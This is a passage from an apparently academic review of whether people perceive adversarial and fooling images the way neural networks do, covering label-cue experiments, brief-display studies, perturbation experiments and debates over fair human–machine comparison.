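Other experiments test whether hearing a word helps people detect that anything is there. In Lupyan and Spivey's *Making the Invisible Visible* (2010), participants said whether a letter had appeared in a very brief display. Hearing the letter's name beforehand raised d′, but seeing a preview of the letter did not. Only the correct name helped. A general readiness to say "yes" cannot explain the benefit, because d′ measures sensitivity separately from response bias.

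Lupyan and Ward reported a similar result in 2013 for pictures of everyday objects. They used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a picture while the other sees a rapidly changing pattern that keeps the picture out of awareness. A correct name raised people's sensitivity to the hidden picture, and a wrong one made them worse at detecting it.

People might do better in such experiments because they expect the named object. *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness* (Paffen, Sahakian and colleagues, 2021) therefore used spoken words that did not predict which picture would follow. Pictures that matched the word still reached awareness sooner, which makes deliberate expectation a less likely explanation. But response times do not separate sensitivity from bias as cleanly as d′ does, because someone who responds sooner may have seen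 the picture sooner or may have needed less evidence before pressing the button.

Many studies of this kind instead use a matching task, in which people hear a word or a sound, then see a picture and say whether the two go together. *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations* argues that the word helps by calling up the object's shape. But the word is part of the question in these tasks, so people may answer faster because the comparison is easier. Morucci, Giannelli and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *Spoken words affect visual object recognition* and noted that researchers still do not fully understand how words help.

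### Naming the target before or after a rapid sequence

If a word changes how people see a picture, it should help more when it comes before the picture than after. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) compared the two orders in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*. In RSVP (rapid serial visual presentation), pictures follow one another in the same place with no gap, so each one interferes with people's processing of the one before.

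In their first experiment, 32 people watched sequences of six photographs they had never seen before, at 13, 27, 53 or 80 milliseconds per picture. Half of them read a description of the target, such as "swan" or "traffic jam", just before the sequence, and the other half just after. All of them then said whether the target had appeared. A quarter of the sequences had no target, so the researchers could count false alarms and calculate d′.

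People did better than chance at every speed, whether the name came before or after the pictures. At 80 milliseconds they did much better with the name first. At 13 milliseconds having the name first didn't help: average d′, estimated from the reported test statistics, was about 0.7 with the name before and 1.1 with the name after. A second experiment with 12 pictures per sequence gave similar results, except that the advantage of having the name first did not depend reliably on speed.

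After each sequence that contained a target, participants also chose between two photographs that both fitted the description. In the first experiment, those who had correctly said "yes" picked the right photograph 73% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had missed the target. So people who detected a swan had usually noticed more about the picture than that it showed a swan.

Potter and colleagues concluded that a picture's meaning can emerge from a single forward pass through the visual system. They reasoned that signals from higher brain areas would take at least 50 milliseconds to return to earlier ones, and several more pictures would have appeared by then. If they are right, the brain can extract the meaning without knowing in advance what to look for.

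Other researchers later challenged the 13-millisecond figure. They suspected that photographs make poor masks, because a plain area such as sky does little to erase the part of the picture it replaces, leaving the brain more time to process that part. They repeated the experiment with groups of 16 people who read the target's name both before and after the sequence. People again beat chance at 13 milliseconds when the masks were photographs, but when the masks were densely packed coloured lines, they were at chance at 13 and 27 milliseconds and above it only at 53 and 80.

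This challenge weakens the claim about how little time people need, but it doesn't explain why, at 80 milliseconds, the name helped more when it came first. People who read the name first can look for the target, while people who read it afterwards must search their memory of six or 12 briefly shown pictures. The comparison controls for bias, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from seeing and how much from remembering.

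### Perception, judgement or memory

In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl argued that no study had convincingly shown that knowledge, desires or language change what people see. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, and gave Lupyan and Ward's work as one example. They thought a handful of recurring mistakes explained the results, and that the effects were often on judgement, memory or attention rather than perception.

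In one study, people who thought about an unethical act rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study but replaced the numbers with grey patches. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should cancel out. People still chose darker patches, so remembering a misdeed had apparently changed how they answered, not how the room looked.

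In a 1947 experiment, children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size. In follow-up studies, the effect appeared only when people judged the coins from memory, not while looking at them.

The edge-detection experiment is harder to explain this way, since the observers did not have to judge or recall the object. But Firestone and Scholl accept that visual experience can make people more sensitive to certain shapes. They cite evidence that people tend to see a familiar outline as the figure rather than the background, and that this tendency disappears when the shape is upside down, even if people know what it is. Studying the photographs might likewise have trained the observers' vision, independently of what they knew about the objects. This objection applies less to the students who learned only names, but they too may have found the cake during training and become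 used to seeing it.

Brain recordings have not settled whether knowing a label changes how people see an image. In the last experiment of *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, 16 people showed a larger electrical brain response about 120 milliseconds after an image appeared if they had learned its name. The researchers took this as a sign that knowledge affects an early stage of vision. Firestone and Scholl, however, give little weight to signals that travel back to visual areas, because those areas also take part in imagery and recall. *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects* describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding effects of language only after early visual processing.

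The journal published the article together with replies from other researchers, many of whom disagreed. Some argued that the effects of attention already show that perception is not independent of the rest of the mind. Others argued that seeing and thinking are too intertwined to separate.

The dispute matters less for fooling images than it might seem. Even if Firestone and Scholl are right, a label could draw someone's attention to the relevant part of a picture, and they could then recognise the object by ordinary seeing. Firestone also applied his distinction to his own later work, when he and Zhou wrote in 2019 that their experiments may concern human "cognition" more than "perception".

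### What a label could do to a fooling image

A two-tone image of a leopard is made from a picture of a leopard, so the word "leopard" can help people find something that is really there. A fooling image has no such original. The word "volcano" might make the orange curve look like a volcano, help viewers notice a partial likeness, or only help them rule out the other answers.

If the label makes people really recognise the image, the choice of foils should hardly affect their answers, because someone who now sees a volcano won't choose "table lamp". People should also be able to trace the volcano's outline, and their tracings should agree with one another. They might also become better at detecting faint edges along that outline, as Teufel and colleagues' observers did.

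A partial likeness is weaker, and Zhou and Firestone compare it to a snakeskin shoe, which resembles a snake without appearing to be one. If viewers see only a partial likeness to a volcano, they should slightly prefer the label "volcano" to labels for other things that glow, but they should also say that the picture does not really show a volcano. They would agree about which part looks like lava, but probably not about where the mountain is.

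If the label only helps people rule out other labels, they should have no preference between "volcano" and "table lamp", and learning the machine's answer would not help them notice anything new in the picture.

The results suggest that seeing a label rarely triggers recognition. In the critics' first experiment, the word "volcano" was on the screen whether the foils were random or competitive, so it had the same chance to change what people saw. Yet mean agreement fell almost to chance when the foils were competitive. People who had recognised the object would have had little reason to switch to a competitive foil, even if the foils suggested likenesses of their own.

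It is harder to rule out that the images partly resemble what their labels name. Zhou and Firestone's participants preferred the network's first choice to its second on about 62% of trials, as one would expect if some labels fit slightly better than their closest rivals. Zhou and Firestone also think the images look like pinwheels and bagels, or at least more like them than like baseballs or roofs. But a viewer who was only eliminating alternatives could say the same, since baseballs and roofs are poor matches for an orange-yellow blob.

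A yes-or-no test would help to separate these accounts. Half of the viewers would see a fooling image with the machine's label, and the other half would see it with a competitive foil. Each viewer would say whether the picture looks like the thing named. "Yes" to the machine's label would count as a hit and "yes" to the foil as a false alarm. If 60% of the first group agreed that the orange curve looks like a volcano, and 60% of the second agreed that it looks like a table lamp, d′ would be zero, even though most people who were given the machine's label had accepted it.

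## Whether brief displays show fast recognition of adversarial images

Someone who can study the orange curve for as long as they like has time to compare it with "volcano" and "table lamp". If people saw a picture for only a fraction of a second and still favoured the machine's label, slow reasoning would be a less likely explanation. Researchers have tested this mainly with perturbed images, in which the original cat or aeroplane is still visible. They measure whether the perturbation shifts people's answers towards the target class, which can happen without anyone recognising the target.

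### What a brief display rules out

In a masked display, a picture appears for tens of milliseconds, then meaningless patterns (the mask) replace it and interrupt the processing that would otherwise continue after it disappears. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose this method in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* partly because brief displays lower people's accuracy enough to make small effects measurable. People with unlimited time seldom mistake a cat for a dog, so a weak influence on their answers would hardly show.

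The other reason concerns the signals that later visual areas of the brain send back to earlier ones, which the networks in this experiment lack. A brief display leaves little time for these return signals, so researchers think it makes human vision work more like a network's single forward pass. The displays lasted 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Potter and colleagues had estimated that return signals need at least 50 milliseconds, so these displays probably limited the signals without preventing them.

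The time limit applied only to viewing the picture. After the mask, participants had at least another 2.2 seconds to answer, which is long enough to think about what they remembered. They also knew the two possible answers in advance, because each session used a single pair. Someone waiting for "spider or snake" can watch for thin legs or a long curved body and answer from that clue alone. A brief display makes the picture harder to inspect, but it doesn't rule out guided guessing.

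An experimenter could remove most of this help by revealing the options only after the mask and changing them on every trial. None of the studies described here did both.

### Pictures of neither a cat nor a dog

Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks at once so that their perturbations would have a good chance of working on people. They put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to blur pictures increasingly towards the edges, much as the eye does when a person looks at the centre. This made the perturbations less likely to rely on details too fine for a viewer 61 centimetres from the screen to see. In most of the experiment, the perturbations could change each colour value by up to 32 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People can notice changes of that size, but with unlimited time they would generally still see the original object.

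The 38 participants sorted pictures into cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Some pictures had no perturbation, some had one designed to make networks classify them as the wrong member of the pair, and some had the same kind of perturbation flipped upside down before the researchers added it. Flipping keeps the amount of visual noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations almost never changed the classifications of two networks that weren't used to make them.

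The table counts the people whose accuracy was lower with the perturbation than without it, and lower than with the flipped version.

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than with unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Many of the same researchers describe the experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They report that errors were between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped versions.

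More errors do not show that people saw the target class. A perturbation could hide a cat's whiskers, and in a two-way choice anyone who misses the cat can only answer "dog". The flipped version is an imperfect control for this, because it may cover less important parts of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues raised the same concern after they gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. People still made more errors with the perturbation (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%).

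Elsayed and colleagues addressed this problem with what they called the "false" condition. They took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat", with a slightly higher limit of 40 levels. Participants still had to choose one of those two answers, so both were wrong. If the perturbation only obscured the aeroplane, people's choices would have no reason to match the target class. Each class was the target equally often, so someone who always answered "dog" would match it on half the trials, no better than chance.

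People chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables, and these differences were also significant. Elsayed and colleagues plotted the rates but did not state the percentages.

Response times followed the same order, with people answering fastest in the spider and snake sessions and slowest in the vegetable sessions. Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between the size of the effect and the response time, though with only three groups this is weak evidence. Comparing individual trials is more useful. People chose the target significantly more often than chance when they answered quickly, but not when they answered slowly. The researchers suggest that people were more confident when the perturbation had worked on them.

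This counts against the idea that people chose the target by careful reasoning, which should have taken longer. But people can answer quickly without recognising the image. Someone with a finger on each of two buttons can respond to a snake-like curve before identifying anything. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up or strengthened edges and changed textures. These changes could provide such clues, although the researchers did not test how the perturbations worked.

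When the correct answer was available, people instead tended to take longer over perturbed pictures than over the others, though only two of those comparisons were statistically significant. Features of the real cat may have competed with features of the dog, as the researchers also suggest.

The false condition is good evidence that the perturbations carried some information about their target class that people could use at a glance, but much weaker evidence of recognition, because nobody could answer "aeroplane". Someone who plainly saw an aeroplane, but thought its texture looked slightly more like fur than like anything else, would count as choosing "dog". Dujmović and colleagues attribute people's success with fooling images partly to the limited answers on offer, and the same explanation could apply here.

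A smaller weakness is that some of the pictures might have looked a little like their target before they were altered. The researchers kept only pictures whose perturbation fooled at least seven of the ten networks, and people in this condition saw no unaltered or flipped versions.

### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this weakness by showing people two altered versions of one picture and asking, for example, "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since both versions showed the same object, the object itself could not favour either answer. Both images stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

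They also made the perturbations much smaller, with maximum changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They thought Zhou and Firestone's images were altered so obviously that a participant could make an educated guess about how other people would answer. They wanted to know whether people respond even to changes that look like harmless noise.

In the table, a cat stands for whichever class the question named. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how much more often than 50% of the time people chose the predicted picture, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

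| Experiment | Original picture | Two versions on the screen | People | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | One made more cat-like to networks, one made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards another class, such as "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

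The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, but people might have preferred the predicted picture because the perturbation had sharpened it. Experiment 3 balances the amount of noise, but the mirrored noise may be harder to see against the picture. The researchers checked this and found that people judged the unmirrored version to be more distorted. In a separate control, however, distortion did not explain which picture people called more cat-like.

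Experiment 4 is the most convincing. The same pair of pictures appeared with both questions, in alternating blocks, and people's choices changed with the question. If they had favoured the sharper or noisier picture, they would have chosen it as both the more cat-like and the more truck-like. The drawback is that the task was odd, since people had to say which of two pictures of omelettes looked more like a cat.

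The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was reliable even at 2 levels out of 255. In Experiment 4, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials at that size. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The d′ scale from the earlier calculations shows how far apart these are:

people: √2 × z(0.52) ≈ 0.07;

network: √2 × z(0.853) ≈ 1.5.

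If people had recognised a cat on some trials and guessed on all the others, they would have needed to recognise it on only 4% of trials to reach 52%. The true share was probably even lower. Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that neither picture looks anything like a cat, and that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People also made few mistakes when asked to classify single pictures with the largest perturbation, so they still saw the original object.

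These participants knew which class to look for before they compared the pictures, and the experiment measured only which picture they preferred. It shows that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, and that these patterns can bias a choice without producing recognition. People could look for as long as they wanted, so the bias does not depend on a brief display.

Pictures that swayed a separate network more also tended to sway people more, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29. In another experiment, people chose between perturbations made with convolutional networks and ones made with transformers, and they preferred the ones made with transformers. Those perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, which suggests that subtle changes to shape account for part of the effect.

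Firestone had cited the 2018 study as a sign that people decipher adversarial images better when the attack accounts for how the eye works. The 2018 researchers suspected the same after informally comparing a few pictures made with and without the retinal layer. But when Veerabadran and colleagues tested the layer on people, they could not detect a reliably strong increase in the attack's effect. Some static images may still contain details too faint to see, but the 2018 study now gives this explanation less support.

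### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The effects are much larger when the perturbations come from a network that has had *adversarial training*. During this training, a program perturbs the photographs to fool the network, which has to give the correct label anyway. Small perturbations then fool the network less easily. To change its answer, a program usually has to make changes that also mean something to people.

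Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to turn one animal into another. They limited the total change by its length,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ 30,

where each δ is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, and a picture has n = 150,528 of these values. Spread evenly, a total of 30 would change each value by about 0.077, or 20 levels out of 255. The program can also concentrate the change in a few places. For comparison, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130.

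Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask. After a short blank screen, participants had unlimited time to choose one of nine animal names, such as "dog", "bird" or "crab". The names appeared only after the picture, but they were the same nine every time, so participants soon knew the options.

When the program only tried to move the network away from the correct class, about 90% of people's answers were something other than the original animal. When it aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The researchers adjusted these figures for careless answers. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had no targeted effect on people, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target class within the same limit, so the amount of change cannot explain the result.

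This is much closer to recognition than anything in the other studies. If people recognised the target class on a share r of trials and otherwise guessed evenly among the nine names, then

r + (1 − r) / 9 = 0.60,

which gives an r of about 55%. That is a rough figure, since partial likenesses could also have guided the answers. But the original animal was among the options, and anyone who still saw a dog could say so. On the d′ scale, 60% with nine options is about 1.7, compared with 0.91 when Zhou and Firestone's participants chose between the machine's label and a random one.

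The brief display seems to have mattered little. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the disruption test with displays from 100 to 800 milliseconds and got largely the same result. People can take more than a first glance in 800 milliseconds, so the effect of these perturbations does not depend on people having too little time to correct a first impression.

But if most people now see a bird, it is doubtful whether the picture is still adversarial. Elsayed and colleagues discussed this problem in 2018, asking whether they had fooled their participants or changed what the pictures really showed. They could answer that they had fooled them, because people with more time generally still saw the original object. That answer is harder to defend for pictures that most people put in the new class. It may be more accurate to say that Gaziv and colleagues used a network to redraw a dog as a bird while changing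 the picture as a whole fairly little.

People largely followed the adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks rely on features that people also use. But the ordinary network's perturbations barely changed people's answers, so the experiment does not show that people can decipher the images that fool an ordinary network such as AlexNet.

Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise instead of photographs, which brings the result closer to a fooling image. People chose the target class on 70% of trials, although the program often failed to make a convincing picture for some classes. People performed at chance on the static images that Dujmović and colleagues made using ordinary networks. The tasks differed, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but the kind of network that guides the program probably matters a great deal.

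### Later studies

If these networks have found features that people use, strengthening the features of the *correct* class should make a picture easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE* with 62 people, who saw animals for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 names. Accuracy rose from 75% with the original photographs to as much as 84% with the altered ones. Standard ways of improving a photograph, such as increasing its contrast, had no significant effect.

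The experiment shows that people can use these features after a very short look. The animal named by the label really was in the picture, so the experiment tested ordinary recognition and cannot show that people would find a target class in a picture of something else.

More recent work limits how much likeness we can infer from these successes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagree. A program adjusted the input to an image generator until, for instance, one network confidently labelled the picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

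Across the four networks in the study, agreement with people ranged from 48.6% to 51.3%. The design forces the average to be 50%, because the two networks being compared always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The average therefore can't show whether people recognised the images, but a difference between networks could, and no network did notably better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who categorised pictures as one of the networks does, that network reached about 86% to 88% agreement. None of the four came near this with real people, even when the people said they were certain.

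The researchers also tested 17 adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures, so the design did not predetermine their scores. On average, these networks agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The networks therefore often agree with people, but they draw the boundaries between classes in different places. Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations could work by adding features that lead both people and networks to see a bird, even if people and networks would classify many other pictures differently.

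People had only two labels to choose from, so their agreement with one another does not prove that they recognised a lion or a race car. Some of the pictures were ambiguous or hard to describe, and people could have agreed on which label fitted better even if neither fitted well. Their confidence ratings help a little, because a person who is certain is less likely to be choosing between two poor matches.

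Other recent experiments also limit people to a fixed list of answers. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers generated 20,000 digit images designed to make networks uncertain or make them disagree. They asked people "What number is this image?" and accepted only the digits from 0 to 9. After exclusions, they had more than 116,000 answers from 246 people. The distribution of answers shows which digits an image suggests, but someone who saw only a scribble still had to name a digit.

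A "neither" button, like the "cannot tell" button in Borji's task, would be especially useful in the false condition of the 2018 experiment, because people who saw an aeroplane could press it. If people still chose "dog" more often for pictures perturbed towards "dog" than for pictures perturbed towards "cat", there would be better reason to think that some of them had briefly seen a dog.

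## Whether forced choice is a fair comparison between people and machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that AlexNet could not describe what a picture looks like, however it processed it, because it can only divide 100% probability among its 1,000 labels. A person shown one of the images that AlexNet labels a crossword puzzle, for example, might mention vertical bars in black, white and grey on a swirling background.

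Zhou and Firestone had already defended forced choice by arguing that if people can give any answer while a network has to pick a label, some of the difference between their answers comes from the rules of the task rather than from what each detects in the picture. Networks don't engage in "free classification", they wrote, so people who choose from a list are doing what the network does.

They also argued that nothing inside AlexNet corresponds to the difference between fast recognition and slow reasoning. If so, it makes little sense to object that the participants were reasoning while the network was recognising.

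This reply is reasonable, but Zhou and Firestone themselves say that the lack of this distinction suggests an even deeper difference between networks and people. And if nobody can say whether AlexNet recognises a bagel, agreement with AlexNet cannot show that people recognise one. Firestone's later paper differs slightly, suggesting that a network's single forward pass may correspond better to fast, early vision than to slower thought. If so, the contrast between fast and slow does matter to the comparison, and brief displays would be fairer than unlimited viewing.

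### Looking like a thing and looking to be that thing

Researchers often compare adversarial images to optical illusions, in which people misjudge what is in front of them, as when two equal lines look unequal. But in Zhou and Firestone's example of a dog-shaped cloud, people who point out the dog don't think there is an animal in the sky. AlexNet's label for the blob doesn't show which of these cases it resembles, because the label could mean that the blob is a bagel or only that "bagel" fits better than the other 999 labels.

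Softmax confidence is relative to the available labels, so a high value does not show whether a machine has recognised an object or only picked the best label on offer. Firestone points out that a person who has to choose from "crossword puzzle", "bagel", "starfish" and "school bus" might also be very sure of "crossword puzzle". That person would be sure that it was the best of the four labels, without believing that the picture showed a crossword.

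Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks might agree with people about the blob if they could express the difference. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested a similar idea using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches any piece of text. They collected about 500 pictures of real things in 16 categories and 700 look-alikes, including toys, statues, drawings and chance patterns. CLIP compared each picture with two descriptions, such as "a photo of a real dog" and "an image of an object that looks like a dog".

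With the best pair of descriptions, CLIP chose correctly for 81% of the pictures. Always answering "look-alike" would have scored about 58%, and some other wordings scored barely higher. Cohen and colleagues then tried a method that didn't use descriptions. CLIP represents each picture as 512 numbers, so they subtracted the average for real things from the average for look-alikes in 15 of the categories, and used the difference to sort pictures in the sixteenth. This method was 88% accurate alone and about 95% accurate when combined with a description.

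So CLIP contains more information about the distinction than its response to a written description shows. But the result is only suggestive for fooling images, because a model could detect a drawing's lines or a toy's plastic surface without recognising that the picture merely resembles a dog. The researchers also reported the cut-offs and settings that worked best. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so its success does not show that AlexNet has similar information.

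According to *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026), even state-of-the-art detectors fail to find the animals that people see in real clouds. A user names the object for these detectors to find, so they cannot be failing only because they have no way to say "looks like", and they seem to miss the likeness itself.

### What a test lets a system show

Firestone's wider argument rests on a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do, and *performance* is what it does on a given occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who gets lost in a very long sentence may know the grammar but run out of memory.

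Psychologists who compare minds distinguish between what a subject knows and what it can show. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. In tests that only require looking, babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expected it to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference between minds. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers tried teaching one, Nim Chimpsky, to sign. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

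Firestone recommends similar care with networks. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or adapt the task to each. He presents the fooling-image experiments as an example of giving people a machine's limits. He also thinks asking for a single label may hide similarities. Looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one person might say "man" and another "marble", although each would probably have given the other's answer next. Asking each person for a ranked list would show this.

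Some of his examples are better supported than others. He relied on the 2018 study that put a model of the retina in front of networks as his example of giving machines human limits, but the later test on people found no reliably strong benefit from that layer. The case for adapting the task is stronger, since letting a machine select its own image fragments removed an apparent difference between it and people.

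Firestone also describes a difference between people and machines that he thinks remains in a fair test. Other researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. People and the networks had the same two answers to choose from, and poor human eyesight could not explain the difference.

The competitive-foil result arguably meets the same standard. People could see the orange curve clearly, as Firestone accepts for patterned images, and they had a list of mostly familiar words, yet they showed little preference for the network's label. The choice of foils is still open to dispute, but people often chose another label even though "volcano" was on the list.

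Firestone's distinction is also difficult to use in defence of forced choice because limits on performance can create a similarity as well as hide one. If a list of labels excludes "vertical bars on a swirling background", it removes an answer on which people and AlexNet would have differed. Firestone notes that people and machines can perform alike for different reasons, but his paper is mostly about differences that disappear under fairer conditions.

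Comparisons can also be unfair because they flatter people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Zhou and Firestone's work helps correct this because they recorded what people chose instead of assuming what they would say.

### Unequal lists

Dujmović and colleagues think that Zhou and Firestone's 2019 forced-choice experiments did not put people in the network's position. AlexNet picked its label from 1,000, with more than 99% confidence for the images that Dujmović's team tested. People in the 2019 experiments had between two and 48 options.

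One could try to equalise the lists by shortening the network's. Suppose that the network gives its winning label a share p among all 1,000 labels, and gives the foils on a participant's list a combined share q. If softmax used only the labels on that list, the network's confidence in the winner would become

p / (p + q).

If p is 99%, q can be at most 1%, so the result is at least 99% whatever the foils are. But people's agreement fell almost to chance when the foils were competitive. Giving people and machines the same list of labels therefore doesn't remove the difference between them.

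How well the foils fit the image matters more here than how many there are, and AlexNet's full list includes every competitive foil a researcher could choose from ImageNet.

Some of the differences favour the network. It learned from an average of about 1,300 photographs per label, while a participant may never have heard of a lesser panda. It also compares every picture with every label, while people facing 48 labels probably skipped some. Forced choice is fairer than comparing a free description with a fixed label, but it equalises only one of the conditions that affect the answers.

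### From matching answers to a shared mechanism

In their reply to Firestone's review, Dujmović and colleagues say that above-chance agreement is interesting only if it helps to show whether the human mind resembles these networks. They believe such agreement can arise between fundamentally different systems. Inferring resemblance from agreement requires assuming that matching answers come from shared features of the image and that shared features imply a shared mechanism, and either assumption can be wrong.

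Matching answers can be misleading. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) gave 400 photographs of real faces to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, two models that answer questions about pictures, and asked them to choose a category, such as "human", "animal" or "other". Both answered "human" every time. The researchers also tested photographs of objects that look like faces, and replaced each face-like region with a patch of its average colour. LLaVA-1.5 never called these patches human, while Qwen2-VL always did. The models' perfect agreement on the real faces is therefore no evidence that both were relying on the face.

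A habit like Qwen2-VL's could not produce Zhou and Firestone's results, because a participant who always favoured "bagel" would gain nothing on average. Their participants must have used something in the pictures, but not necessarily what AlexNet used. A person might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" because of the blob's colour, while AlexNet responded mainly to its curved edge.

Noise images offer a more direct way to look for shared features. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) describes studies in which people look for a face or a letter in pure noise. Averaging the images in which a person reports seeing one estimates the pattern they were looking for. Researchers have also used white noise to recover the patterns behind a classifier's labels. Label choices alone cannot show whether a person's pattern for "bagel" resembles a network's. Comparing their averages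 would, but neither side in the dispute tried this.

Even a shared feature does not imply a shared mechanism. A very short program could count orange pixels and output "volcano" above some threshold. A person might choose "volcano" for the same orange because it brings lava to mind, but the program would have nothing like the person's knowledge of volcanoes. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives a similar warning about real networks. A mechanism that is sufficient for a visual reasoning task may not be necessary for it, and feedback between layers may not be necessary for tasks that researchers had thought required it. This weakens Firestone's example of the nine networks, since the researchers had blamed that failure on a basic limit of networks without feedback.

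Zhou and Firestone claim only some similarity in the features that people and machines use, or can use. They therefore need to infer similar features from similar answers, but they don't need to infer a similar mechanism from similar features. Their critics do make a claim about mechanism, arguing that because people and machines disagree, they must work in fundamentally different ways. That inference has exceptions too. As Firestone points out, two people can see the dress in the same photograph as black and blue or as white and gold, and nobody concludes that their brains work on different principles.

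Differences between people and networks can also come from training and disappear when the training changes. Many networks label a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture was no longer a reliable clue, the networks labelled such images as cats. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021) concludes that a network's reliance on texture may reflect a biased set of training photographs rather than how networks in general process images. According to the article, it is still unclear how many of the apparent differences between networks and people are real and how many come from unfair tests.

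### What it would mean to classify in the same way

The journal's reviewers asked the critics what it means for two systems to categorise images in the same way, a question that applies to both sides. People don't all agree with one another, and neither do networks, so the reviewers wanted a clear criterion and evidence that networks differ less among themselves than they differ from people. They also suggested that people and networks may categorise most pictures similarly, and that adversarial images may be edge cases in which a network fails to detect the deception.

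Dujmović and colleagues answered that adversarial images are not edge cases, because networks classify them as confidently as ordinary photographs, each class has countless such images, and many kinds of network are vulnerable. These are good reasons to take the failure seriously, but they don't fully answer the reviewers. A network that cannot reject a picture may be confident about an edge case, and there can be countless pictures of a kind that cameras hardly ever produce.

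To meet the request for a criterion, the critics ran their experiment with ten networks, which agreed with one another far more often than with people. This difference is less informative than it looks, because the experiment used only images that at least nine of the networks labelled the same way. Nine agreeing networks account for 36 of the 45 possible pairs, so the selection guaranteed at least 80% agreement between networks.

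They also found that people agreed with one another more than with the networks. With four labels on offer, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. People chose the machine's label slightly less often than that, so agreement between people was almost bound to be higher. Their more useful finding is that selecting images on which the networks agreed did not bring people's choices any closer to the networks' choices.

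Images that nobody selected for agreement allow a better comparison. When researchers evolved images to fool GoogLeNet, AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of them. With 1,000 possible labels, that is a d′ of about 2.4, on a scale that adjusts for the number of options. Agreement between people and AlexNet, measured with random foils, gave a d′ of about 0.9. The comparison is rough because the images and foils differed, but the two networks clearly agreed with each other more than people agreed with AlexNet. Even so, the networks disagreed on almost four images in five, and few researchers would say they work in fundamentally different ways.

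The reviewers also proposed training two copies of AlexNet on separate photographs of the same classes, then giving each copy the images that fool the other. If the copies agreed only at chance, people's chance-level agreement with a network would not show that people and machines see the images differently. The critics did not run this test, but cited earlier work suggesting that adversarial images often fool networks trained on different data. They also added to their paper that people's different visual experience might explain some of the disagreement. All ten of their networks had been trained on ImageNet, so the experiment could not separate the effects of network design and training.

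### Models that can name images freely

Part of the fairness argument depends on the machine having to choose from a fixed list of labels, a limit that newer systems no longer have. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates a written answer. That answer can be that the image looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one, or that it shows nothing recognisable. Researchers could therefore give people and a model the same open question about a fooling image and score the answers by the same rules.

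Two brief searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which such models named the fooling images from the 2015 paper. The searches did not cover news or other web pages, so one may exist. Work on illusory faces, noise and missing images gives some idea of what to expect.

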